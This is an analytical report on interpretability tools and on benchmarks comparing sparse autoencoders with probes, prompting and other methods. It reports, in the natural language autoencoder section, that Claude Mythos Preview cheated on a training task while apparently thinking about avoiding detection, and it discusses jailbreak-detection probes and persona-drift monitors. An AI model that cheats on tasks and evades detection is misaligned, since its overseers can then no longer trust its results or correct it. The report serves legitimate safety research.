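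The three replacements were small jobs. Lin and colleagues think such work often takes a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt now that AI models can write the software. That favours the broad-benefit hypothesis, though OpenAI is an unusually attractive partner, and a doctoral student with an equally promising idea might have had to do the work alone.

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are trying to interpret individual weights of the same model. They set a weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change on many pieces of code. They count an interpretation as successful if a short Python function or search pattern predicts when the weight matters. They publish their results on a separate site, Weightpedia, rather than on a modified page, because a page about one feature or neuron has no natural place for a connection between two.

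## Who uses the tools and who keeps them running

If most safety researchers had to build their own tools, as Weightpedia's creators did, improving the shared ones would help them little. Counts of papers, dependent software and hosted material partly show who uses the tools and for what.

### A survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far interpretability research lags behind the best open models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field. They excluded surveys, tutorials, papers without experiments, anything from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed, custom or non-transformer models. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

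In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%, although better open models existed by then. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer that a lack of good open models cannot be the only cause, and that engineering barriers may be another. The barriers they describe are most serious above 70 billion weights, where a researcher has to spread the model over many GPUs. But much smaller models can also score above 40%. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60% and runs on one GPU. The difficulty of distributed computing therefore cannot explain the choice of model in many of the papers.

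Researchers may use small models such as GPT-2 Small for several reasons that NDIF would not change. A researcher who wants to explain every part of a network will prefer one with few parts. Results on GPT-2 Small are also easy to compare with years of earlier results on the same model. Some papers from early 2023 must describe experiments that began before better models appeared.

The 60.6% figure is rough, although the gap itself is not in doubt. The sample reflects one review's choice of citations, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated missing MMLU scores for some older models from models of similar size. They were also presenting a service designed to close the gap they were measuring.

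It is also old, since the review appeared in 2024. Open models with a few billion weights now easily pass 40%, so a repeat of the survey would need a higher threshold. As a rough sign of change, Neuronpedia listed 40 models in October 2026, 11 of them with at least 20 billion weights. Hosting a model doesn't mean anyone studies it, though, and the site's staff were unsure about demand. In June, Lin and Chanin (2026) asked readers of *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* to vote on which models they used or wanted to use for research.

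### Dependent software, courses and downloads

Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote in support of a 2025 funding proposal for TransformerLens on Manifund that over 500 public code repositories depended on the library. This is the best-known figure for reliance on an access library. He named Meta's research division and the safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research among the repositories' owners. He had a reason to pick an impressive number, but this one is easy to check because GitHub lists the public projects that depend on a package.

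The number is harder to interpret than to verify, because it includes abandoned projects and coursework and leaves out private code inside companies. Readers also cannot tell from the owners' names which research programme the code served. For example, Apollo Research's release in Neuronpedia's catalogue is a set of dictionaries, so its use of TransformerLens may not be for auditing, even though Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive people.

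Courses may matter more than repositories, because people tend to keep using what they learned first. In Arthur's model, early adopters similarly influence everyone who follows. The ARENA course trains people entering technical AI safety work. Callum McDougall, who develops its materials, wrote on Manifund that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating the course. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit him with writing its NNsight tutorial. Students therefore encounter two access libraries early on, and neither commits them to SAEs. At least one student has also contributed to the shared tools. According to Lin and colleagues, Zach Goldfine built software for replicating interpretability papers while working through ARENA, and used it on six open models for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper.

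Download counts are incomplete. The Hugging Face page for the ready-made files of the *Jacobian Lens*, a method that Neuronpedia added in 2026, carries the notice "Downloads are not tracked for this model". Where counts exist, automated tests inflate them by reinstalling a library after every change to a project. AI agents will inflate them further, because one researcher can account for 100 downloads if an agent sets up a fresh computer for each of 100 experiments.

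Citations undercount how much a tool is used, because researchers often don't cite the software they used. NDIF asks its users to cite its paper and to email it about anything they publish, which helps it track its impact. Hill and Stein suspected that researchers also under-cite AlphaFold.

None of these measures separates SAE work from other interpretability work. A better measure for the entrenchment hypothesis would be the share of papers at the field's workshops that use dictionaries, counted the same way each year. Like any other count, it would mean little without a record of which papers compared dictionaries with a simpler method.

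### What Neuronpedia has hosted since 2025

*Announcing Neuronpedia* introduced the site as a platform for researchers to test and compare SAEs in one place. The catalogue still reflects that focus. Of the 35 releases Neuronpedia listed in October 2026, 28 are, judging by their titles, dictionaries, tools for scoring dictionaries, or attribution graphs made from them.

The other seven are more recent on the whole. One is AxBench, a comparison of steering methods whose title includes the words "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", so the site distributes evidence against the approach it was built around. The remaining six arrived in 2026, when about two in five of the new releases fell outside the dictionary approach. Neuronpedia's posts give the approximate order:

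| Date of post | Dictionaries and attribution graphs | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Open code and 4 terabytes of data; Matryoshka SAEs | |
| June 2025 | Graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku | |
| August 2025 | Graphs for Qwen3-4B; steering from within a graph | |
| November 2025 | Dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b | |
| January 2026 | Gemma Scope 2 | Assistant Axis |
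| April 2026 | Graphs that also explain attention | OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer |
| May 2026 | More SAEs | Natural language autoencoders |
| June 2026 | More SAEs, 14 in all since May | HeadVis, a browser for attention heads |
| July 2026 | | Jacobian lens |
| October 2026 | | J++ Lens; Drift Calibrator, with the MIT Media Lab |

The range of methods has widened, which counts against a simple version of the entrenchment hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that AI labour widens research, because established laboratories supplied most of the new methods. Lin's interp-engine, the access library he built with AI assistance, now runs all of the site's services, but he announced it at the end of August, after most of them had appeared.

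The widening beyond dictionaries also depends heavily on one company, Anthropic. Neuronpedia features nine releases at the top of its list, and the four that don't use dictionaries all come from Anthropic or its fellows. Anthropic also helps fund the site. An outside group with a new method may not get the same attention. Even OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in 2025, didn't reach Neuronpedia until late April 2026.

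SAEs have not gone away in the meantime. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, includes a new SAE design from the company's fellows.

### What the newer methods compute

The Jacobian lens turns an activation in the middle of a model into a list of words. For each layer, it uses one matrix *J*, which records how a small change at that layer affects the model's final residual vectors, on average. *jspace-lenses*, a set of lenses from an independent replication, gives the formula. If *h* is the activation at some token and *h*′ is the final vector at the same token or a later one, then *J* is the average of ∂*h*′/∂*h* over tokens and prompts. The lens reads an activation by computing

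softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)),

where norm and *W* are the model's own last steps, which turn a final vector into scores for words, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves *h* unchanged, the result is the logit lens, an older method that reads a middle layer as though it were the last one.

For example, Neuronpedia asked a Qwen model, "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" was at the top of the lens's list, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word.

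The lens takes few resources to produce. A lens for all of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 32 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 537 million numbers, which is half as many as one large dictionary for a single place in the model. The released lenses used 1,000 prompts each, and *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a tool that outsiders can run, suggests that about 100 are enough for a useful first version. This helps explain why Neuronpedia could offer lenses for 36 models within a week, while each of the 14 SAEs from May and June covers a single layer of a single model.

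The lens is cheap to use, but it may not be accurate. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. Anthropic also asked an outsider to review its paper publicly. A commenter on that review, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, tried the hosted lens on a model with a known hidden behaviour and called the lens "not yet proven better than word counter".

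A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. A blog summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains that it consists of two models trained together. The first writes a text about the activation *x*, and the second tries to reconstruct *x* from the text alone. The closer the reconstruction *x̂* is to *x*, the better the text scores. An SAE also aims to reconstruct *x*, but from a list of feature values instead of a paragraph. For both methods, a good reconstruction does not prove that the explanation is true. An NLA's two models could settle on phrases that help the second model but mislead a human reader.

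Anthropic reports in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that it used the method on its own models. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the method's text output indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the method helped researchers find the training data responsible.

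The Assistant Axis, by Lu and colleagues, is a direction *v* that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters it might play. A monitor computes *x* · *v* for each activation *x*, and a low value suggests that the model is drifting from the persona. Activation capping intervenes only when the value falls below a threshold *τ*. If *v* has length 1, it adds (*τ* − *x* · *v*)*v*, which brings the value back to exactly *τ*. For instance, with a threshold of 4 and a value of 1, it adds 3*v*. Capping is a form of steering, so it needs an access library but no dictionary. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, demonstrated capping on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They describe the capped version as better at avoiding harmful and sycophantic answers, though "not unbreakable".

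All three methods reached Neuronpedia quickly. The blog post *J-Space* dates Anthropic's paper on the Jacobian lens to 6 July 2026, and Neuronpedia launched its version the same day. By 10 July it had added ten more models. Anthropic released the NLA method together with its Neuronpedia interface. The Assistant Axis demonstration was also a joint project, which Neuronpedia announced on 28 January. These releases were fast because Anthropic and Neuronpedia had prepared in advance, so they are a poor guide to how long an outsider would wait.

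### Research programmes and the tools they use

If the tools help many research programmes, most of those programmes should have documented uses. The table gives one example for each combination with a clear documented case. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and studies of training cover how a model came to behave as it does.

| Programme | Access tools | Dictionary tools | Circuit tools | Newer methods |
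|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing for hidden goals | | Arditi's search for features of misaligned personas, on Neuronpedia | | Signs that Claude was thinking about avoiding detection (Anthropic) |
| Monitoring | Example code for training a probe on NDIF (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues) | | | Assistant Axis monitor for persona drift (Chanin and colleagues) |
| Unlearning | | SAEBench's unlearning test | | |
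| Reverse-engineering | Three Llama neurons that reverse a sentence's meaning (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues) | Transcoder features in place of MLPs (Dunefsky and colleagues) | The Dallas graph (Lin) | An attention head that continues repeated phrases (Lin and Chanin) |
| Studies of training | Added weights for a 70-billion-weight Llama (Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues) | Side-by-side features of base and chat Gemma models (Lin and colleagues) | | Training data behind answers in the wrong language (Anthropic) |

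Dictionary tools appear in four of the five rows, but a filled cell shows only that somebody used the tool, not that it worked better than a simpler one. SAEBench's unlearning test is meant to score SAEs rather than to make any particular model safer.

The access column seems to have fewer entries than it should because researchers rarely mention the software they need to read activations. The Dallas experiment, for example, ran on circuit-tracer, which relies on TransformerLens or NNsight. Three of the column's entries are demonstrations by NNsight's own developers, so they show what the library can do but are little evidence of how often safety teams use it.

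Anthropic's researchers made the discoveries in its two entries by studying Claude, whose weights are private, on the company's own systems rather than with the shared tool. Outsiders can now apply the method to open models through Neuronpedia, and small groups are trying to adapt it. Lin and Chanin report that Caleb DeLeeuw trained early versions of an NLA for a small Gemma model on a consumer GPU with 4 gigabytes of memory. Andy Xu trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Neuronpedia found that Xu's version worked surprisingly well for simple concepts but could not reproduce more complex results, such as a model planning the rhymes of a poem.

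New methods can also make SAEs more useful, and this kind of spillover between competing approaches delays lock-in. Francesco Zaffino used Gemma's NLA, a method from outside the SAE approach, to write explanations of SAE features, and then to explain a different model's features by first translating that model's activations.

Some safety research uses none of these tools. Formal theorists prove results about idealised agents, which have no activations to read. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and the basic version needs only their text. Research on laws and company policies doesn't use the tools either. Better tools could help such work only indirectly, for instance if researchers added a probe to a debate to check whether one side was lying.

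### Who pays for upkeep

Much of this research depends on a few people with modest funding. The 2025 Manifund request was for $10,000 to pay Bryce Meyer for two months of work on TransformerLens, and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. With 500 repositories depending on the library, Meyer's share comes to $10 per repository per month. The full goal of $30,000 would have kept him working on the library for the rest of 2025.

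Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply and paid for the two months himself. He argued that open tools mostly speed up the work of people outside large organisations, and disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time work until the end of the year.

Meyer then needed to step back, and Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson is a software engineer with ten years' experience of business software. He became involved with the library, which hundreds of projects used, through Meyer, whom he knew from an earlier job. He had followed the work on version 3.0 since the previous summer and contributed since the autumn, so the handover went smoothly enough for him to release that version in April. His plan to have Claude draft adapters makes sense because otherwise one person and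 some volunteers would have to keep up with every new model.

Other libraries are in a similar position. Chanin and colleagues name one main developer each for SAELens, circuit-tracer, NNsight and nnterp. Volunteers also help, and in July 2026 Neuronpedia thanked four by name for what it called a surge of contributions to SAELens. Decode, the organisation behind SAELens and Neuronpedia, asks the public for donations. Its site also has grants from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. The computing company Modal donated the processor time for two of the new SAEs.

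NDIF, which is not tied to any one interpretability method, has firmer funding. The US National Science Foundation supports it through a research award, and it runs on Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois. Access is free for people in research and education who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Other researchers can still use NNsight on their own hardware.

Laboratories contribute on a different scale. Google DeepMind and Alibaba trained dictionaries that no volunteer could have afforded, and researchers at Meta supplied transcoders for circuit-tracer. Anthropic had its fellows write circuit-tracer and, according to Lin, spent significant time helping other organisations understand and implement the method. Companies mostly give away the products of methods they already use. This is generous, but it also means that the methods they favour come with trained components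 and expert help, while the maintainers of a neutral library like TransformerLens have had to ask for $10,000. This imbalance is the strongest support in the funding record for the entrenchment hypothesis.

Laboratories can change their research priorities, however. Google DeepMind's team stopped making SAEs its main focus after it had funded the first Gemma Scope, and Anthropic's recent contributions include several methods that don't need a dictionary.

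### What researchers would have done without the tools

Suppose a library has 500 dependent projects, and each would otherwise have written its own hooks in an afternoon. The library would have saved 500 afternoons of work but changed no research. If half the projects would have given up without it, the library would have made 250 projects possible, yet the usage figures would be the same. The figures also leave out people who gave up because no tool existed.

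The Jacobian lens is a rare example of what happens when researchers lack a suitable shared tool, because some people rebuilt it. The *JLence* developer wrote it from scratch in a few hundred lines of code, ran it on a laptop with four open models, and checked it against an independent calculation. The project's description states that no public code existed. Anthropic did publish a library, so the developer either started before it appeared or did not find it. The *J-Lens* developer could not run the official code on an older Mac, so they moved the essential part to another setup and used Anthropic's version only as a reference. For a method this simple, a missing or unsuitable tool delays a capable programmer but does not stop the research. The delay will get shorter as AI agents take over such rewriting.

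Rebuilding did provide a check that a single shared tool cannot, because when separate programs give the same answer, a bug in one of them is less likely to be the explanation. *Jacobian Lens Playground* was easier to make because it combines Anthropic's code with Neuronpedia's fitted matrices, but it would inherit any mistake in either.

The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries take too much compute to retrain on a laptop, so without the published versions most small groups would have studied something else. They might have trained a single small SAE or used probes. Free dictionaries therefore help these groups by changing what they study, which also pulls them towards one approach. Download counts can't show whether the researchers' second choice would have been better.

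A comparison like Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold could separate some of these possibilities. NDIF gave free access to very large models only to researchers with a US affiliation, so they can be compared with everyone else. If engineering barriers kept people on small models, the models studied in eligible groups' papers should have grown faster than those in other papers after the service opened. International collaboration would blur the difference, and American universities may also have bought more GPUs in the same years, but the papers needed for a first attempt are already public.

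## Controlled comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

Free dictionaries encourage small groups to use SAEs, which is harmful only if SAEs work worse than the alternatives or crowd out something better. In early 2025, three teams tested SAEs and simpler methods on the same tasks, and the simpler methods usually performed better. All three teams used dictionaries that laboratories had released in 2024. Newer comparisons have weakened one of the results and cast doubt on some of the scores that researchers use to measure progress.

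### Detecting harmful intent

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. By early 2025 the team wanted to check whether that investment was worthwhile. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make some practical task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contain a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safety training.

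The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which contained jailbreaks and harmless disguises that the probes had not seen in training.

The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. Smith and colleagues expected an SAE probe to do best on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

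Contrary to expectation, an ordinary linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts than probes on SAE features, scoring 0.999. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on a few dozen features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Compared with probes on the original activations, their AUC was only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The larger drop means they misranked about five more of every hundred pairs of one positive and one negative example. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

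Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. They also note that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had used SAE features to remove accidental patterns from the data before training the linear probe.

### Probes on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad match for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is stronger evidence because it uses 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. It compares SAE probes, built from the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers, with five standard methods: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours,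 boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data and then applied it to new data, as a practitioner would. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. Reporting only the best of many SAE probes would have overstated how well SAEs perform, since with enough attempts one of them will do well by luck.

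With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower performance because a method sometimes looks better on the validation data than it really is.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on poor data, where SAEs might be expected to help more, and found no meaningful average advantage in any condition. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer far more common than the other, flipped up to half the labels, and tested eight tasks on altered inputs. One feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

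The study also shows how a weak baseline can make SAEs look useful. When the SAE probes and the baselines both read only the last token of each prompt, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt but the baselines still read only the last token, the SAE win rate on a sample of 60 tasks rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole prompt. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times.

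Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies, so the two are not fully independent. But Nanda's team had spent a year on SAEs and had little to gain from a negative result. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

### Steering with 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford-led group, compared methods for detecting concepts and steering towards them. It drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so every concept was one that an SAE feature supposedly represented. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed them.

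For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept in gibberish.

These are the average results over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

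| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the group's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

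Difference in means is one of the simplest methods. The researcher averages a model's activations on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average on texts that do not, and uses the resulting vector both to detect the concept and to steer the model.

Comparing the two SAE rows shows that much of the detection failure came from the labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. With the same dictionary, AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the feature was chosen using training examples instead of its label. But a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored almost the same.

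The linear probe is simpler than the SAE and was among the best detectors, but it steered worse. A direction that distinguishes two kinds of text isn't necessarily one the model uses to generate text. Prompting and fine-tuning steered best, and neither requires interpreting activations.

Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They suspected that SAEs had steered badly because of poor labels, so they replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. If a feature was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball", for example, they labelled it "baseball". They discarded rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

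With these labels, SAE steering on several topics scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Part of this large improvement probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and the LoRA score came from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the SAE's rating for including the concept was nearly as high as prompting's, unlike with Neuronpedia's labels.

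Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main advantages of SAEs. Someone with thousands of tagged posts could compute a difference in means directly. Jørgensen and Hansen reran only the SAE and prompting baselines, so their results don't show whether their method or a difference in means would steer better with the same tags. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

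### The eight measures in SAEBench

Researchers compare most new SAE designs with other SAEs rather than with simpler methods. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Until then, researchers had mostly judged a design by how accurately it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features.

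| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays off because a more specific one has taken over its role |
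| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact and leave related facts alone, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biological knowledge but keeps other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting features removes a bias from a classifier, such as the use of gender to guess a profession |
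| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's features harms the probe for that concept and no others |

Loss recovered, for example, compares the model's prediction error with the original activation, with the SAE's reconstruction, and with zeros in place of the activation. If these errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the reconstruction avoids (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the error that the zeros add.

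A single script runs all of SAEBench's measures in an hour or two per SAE, and Neuronpedia displays the results. This makes SAEBench convenient and gives it influence over what people work on. A doctoral student can show that a new training loss beats last year's on several measures, and the next student will build on the winner. If the scores are right, many small improvements add up; otherwise, people spend their time on changes that only look like improvements.

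Researchers also can't decide from the ranking whether to use an SAE at all. Karvonen and colleagues state that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, which they kept to cover a wider range of abilities. SAE designs could therefore rise in the ranking for years without matching logistic regression. Under the entrenchment hypothesis, this is how a weak method keeps looking productive.

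### The 2026 audit

Chanin (2026), one of SAEBench's developers, tested the reliability of five of its eight measures and a later addition called sae-probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He left out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which diagnoses one fault. He used reconstruction scores for reference.

He began by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Any variation had to come from the measure, because the SAE never changed. If the five scores have a standard deviation *s*, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.9*s* before a researcher can be 95% confident that the difference is real. The results ranged widely:

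| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, success at changing a fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On that version of TPP, a second SAE would have to score almost twice as high before anyone could trust a single comparison. The noise becomes more misleading as people try more designs. The standard deviation was 0.021, and the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A researcher or an agent who tried 100 equally good designs and kept the best score would therefore report about 0.147, which would look like an improvement of more than 50%.

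Chanin next scored SAEs at many points during training. With 500 features deleted, both SCR and TPP declined as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. He also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the four variants with confidence, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On several others, including some versions of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

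In the last test, he used artificial data whose true features were known. Sparse probing was a fairly good measure of how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones, although nearly all the SAEs scored above 0.99 on its easiest version. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When he deleted 500 features, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. TPP scores with 10 features deleted had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones.

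Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and finds the other measures noisier and less able to distinguish between SAEs than the field assumes. Most of the evidence comes from one small language model and one artificial dataset, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, but a measure that penalises a perfect dictionary is flawed on any model.

The most reliable measure he tested for guiding improvements to SAEs was sae-probes. It uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected for their critical study of whether SAEs were useful.

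*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in the paper's artificial data. According to Chanin, it also found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and editing a model's behaviour. A good score on one of these tests, even a repeatable one, therefore doesn't show that training found the model's concepts.

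### Whether newer designs fix the problems

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the comparisons of early 2025 used older designs with known faults. There is good evidence that newer designs reduce some faults. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increased with dictionary size in every design they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

Smith and colleagues addressed a different fault, which is that some features are active on a large share of all tokens and seldom have a clear meaning. The usual penalty depends only on the average number of active features, so it is the same whether two features are each active on 10% of tokens or one is active on 20% and the other never. The team added a penalty on the square of each feature's frequency. The squares add up to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so training now favours the first. This removed most of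 the overactive features and made reconstruction slightly worse.

The evidence that these repairs make SAEs more useful is much weaker. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of SAEBench's eight measures, but two of those were SCR and TPP, which leaves absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, from the first ReLU version to Matryoshka, as probes on their own tasks. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

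### Whether SAEs are better for discovery

Another reply is that all these tasks involve finding a concept the researcher already has in mind. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a behaviour such as deception, so it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought to label. An SAE is trained without labels, and its features may include concepts the researcher did not expect.

Both probing studies include cases of this. While separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the most useful SAE features responded to question marks. They then found that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks, and they doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

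Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. The AI text more often ended with a full stop and the human text with a space. They first saw this through an SAE feature for punctuation, but then reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly on punctuation.

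SAEs did better in one case. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the label for about 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, probably because the probe had learned from the faulty labels. The probe could also reveal the labelling errors, though, since many sentences on which it differed from the labels were indeed ungrammatical.

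SAEs help with discovery, but other methods can often find the same thing once someone thinks to use them. Kantamneni and colleagues name two remaining advantages of SAEs. An SAE splits the evidence into many separate features, whereas a probe gives only one direction, and Neuronpedia already has the software to label and browse those features. The second advantage comes from the tools rather than the method, so an equally good browser for the texts that activate a probe might shrink the gap.

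Neither study measured how often each method finds a flaw that nobody suspected. To test this directly, researchers could hide various flaws in many datasets and models, give different groups different tools, and count what each group finds in a fixed time. Until someone runs such a test, the argument that SAEs help people discover unsuspected flaws relies on examples from people who already had SAEs.

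### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In response to its results, the DeepMind team announced in its early 2025 post that it was giving lower priority to basic SAE research. It speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. The team planned to compare versions of a model before and after training, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

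In December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this a general policy. The team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer models completely. It now picks problems that suit its skills and that it thinks must be solved for advanced AI to go well, and it measures progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is one that researchers can measure today in place of a later goal. For example, detecting harmful prompts might stand in for detecting a dangerous plan. The team urged others who shared its aims to do the same. Nanda presented the case the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

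The team kept SAEs as one tool among many, particularly for exploring failures that nobody understands. Its rule is to try simple methods first. For example, a researcher who wants to detect harmful prompts would first ask a language model to judge them, then train a linear probe, and would stop there if the probe reached an AUC of 0.999.

The change is a good test of the entrenchment hypothesis, that existing software and past investment keep researchers using a method, because few groups had invested more in dictionaries than this team. It still changed course after about a year of concentrated work, largely because of controlled comparisons.

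The shared tools made those comparisons much easier to run. Wu and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia's labels, and Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the SAEs trained for SAEBench. Without free SAEs, both groups would have had to train their own, and critics could have blamed the results on bad training. Shared SAE tools can therefore help researchers decide to abandon SAEs, as the broad-benefit hypothesis predicts.

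But the same history can be read as a late and partial departure. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight SAE designs dating from October 2023 to December 2024. Broad comparisons with logistic regression and prompting came only after that, although comparing the first design with a linear probe would have taken far less work than inventing seven more. They knew of just two earlier papers that had found SAEs unhelpful on a practical task.

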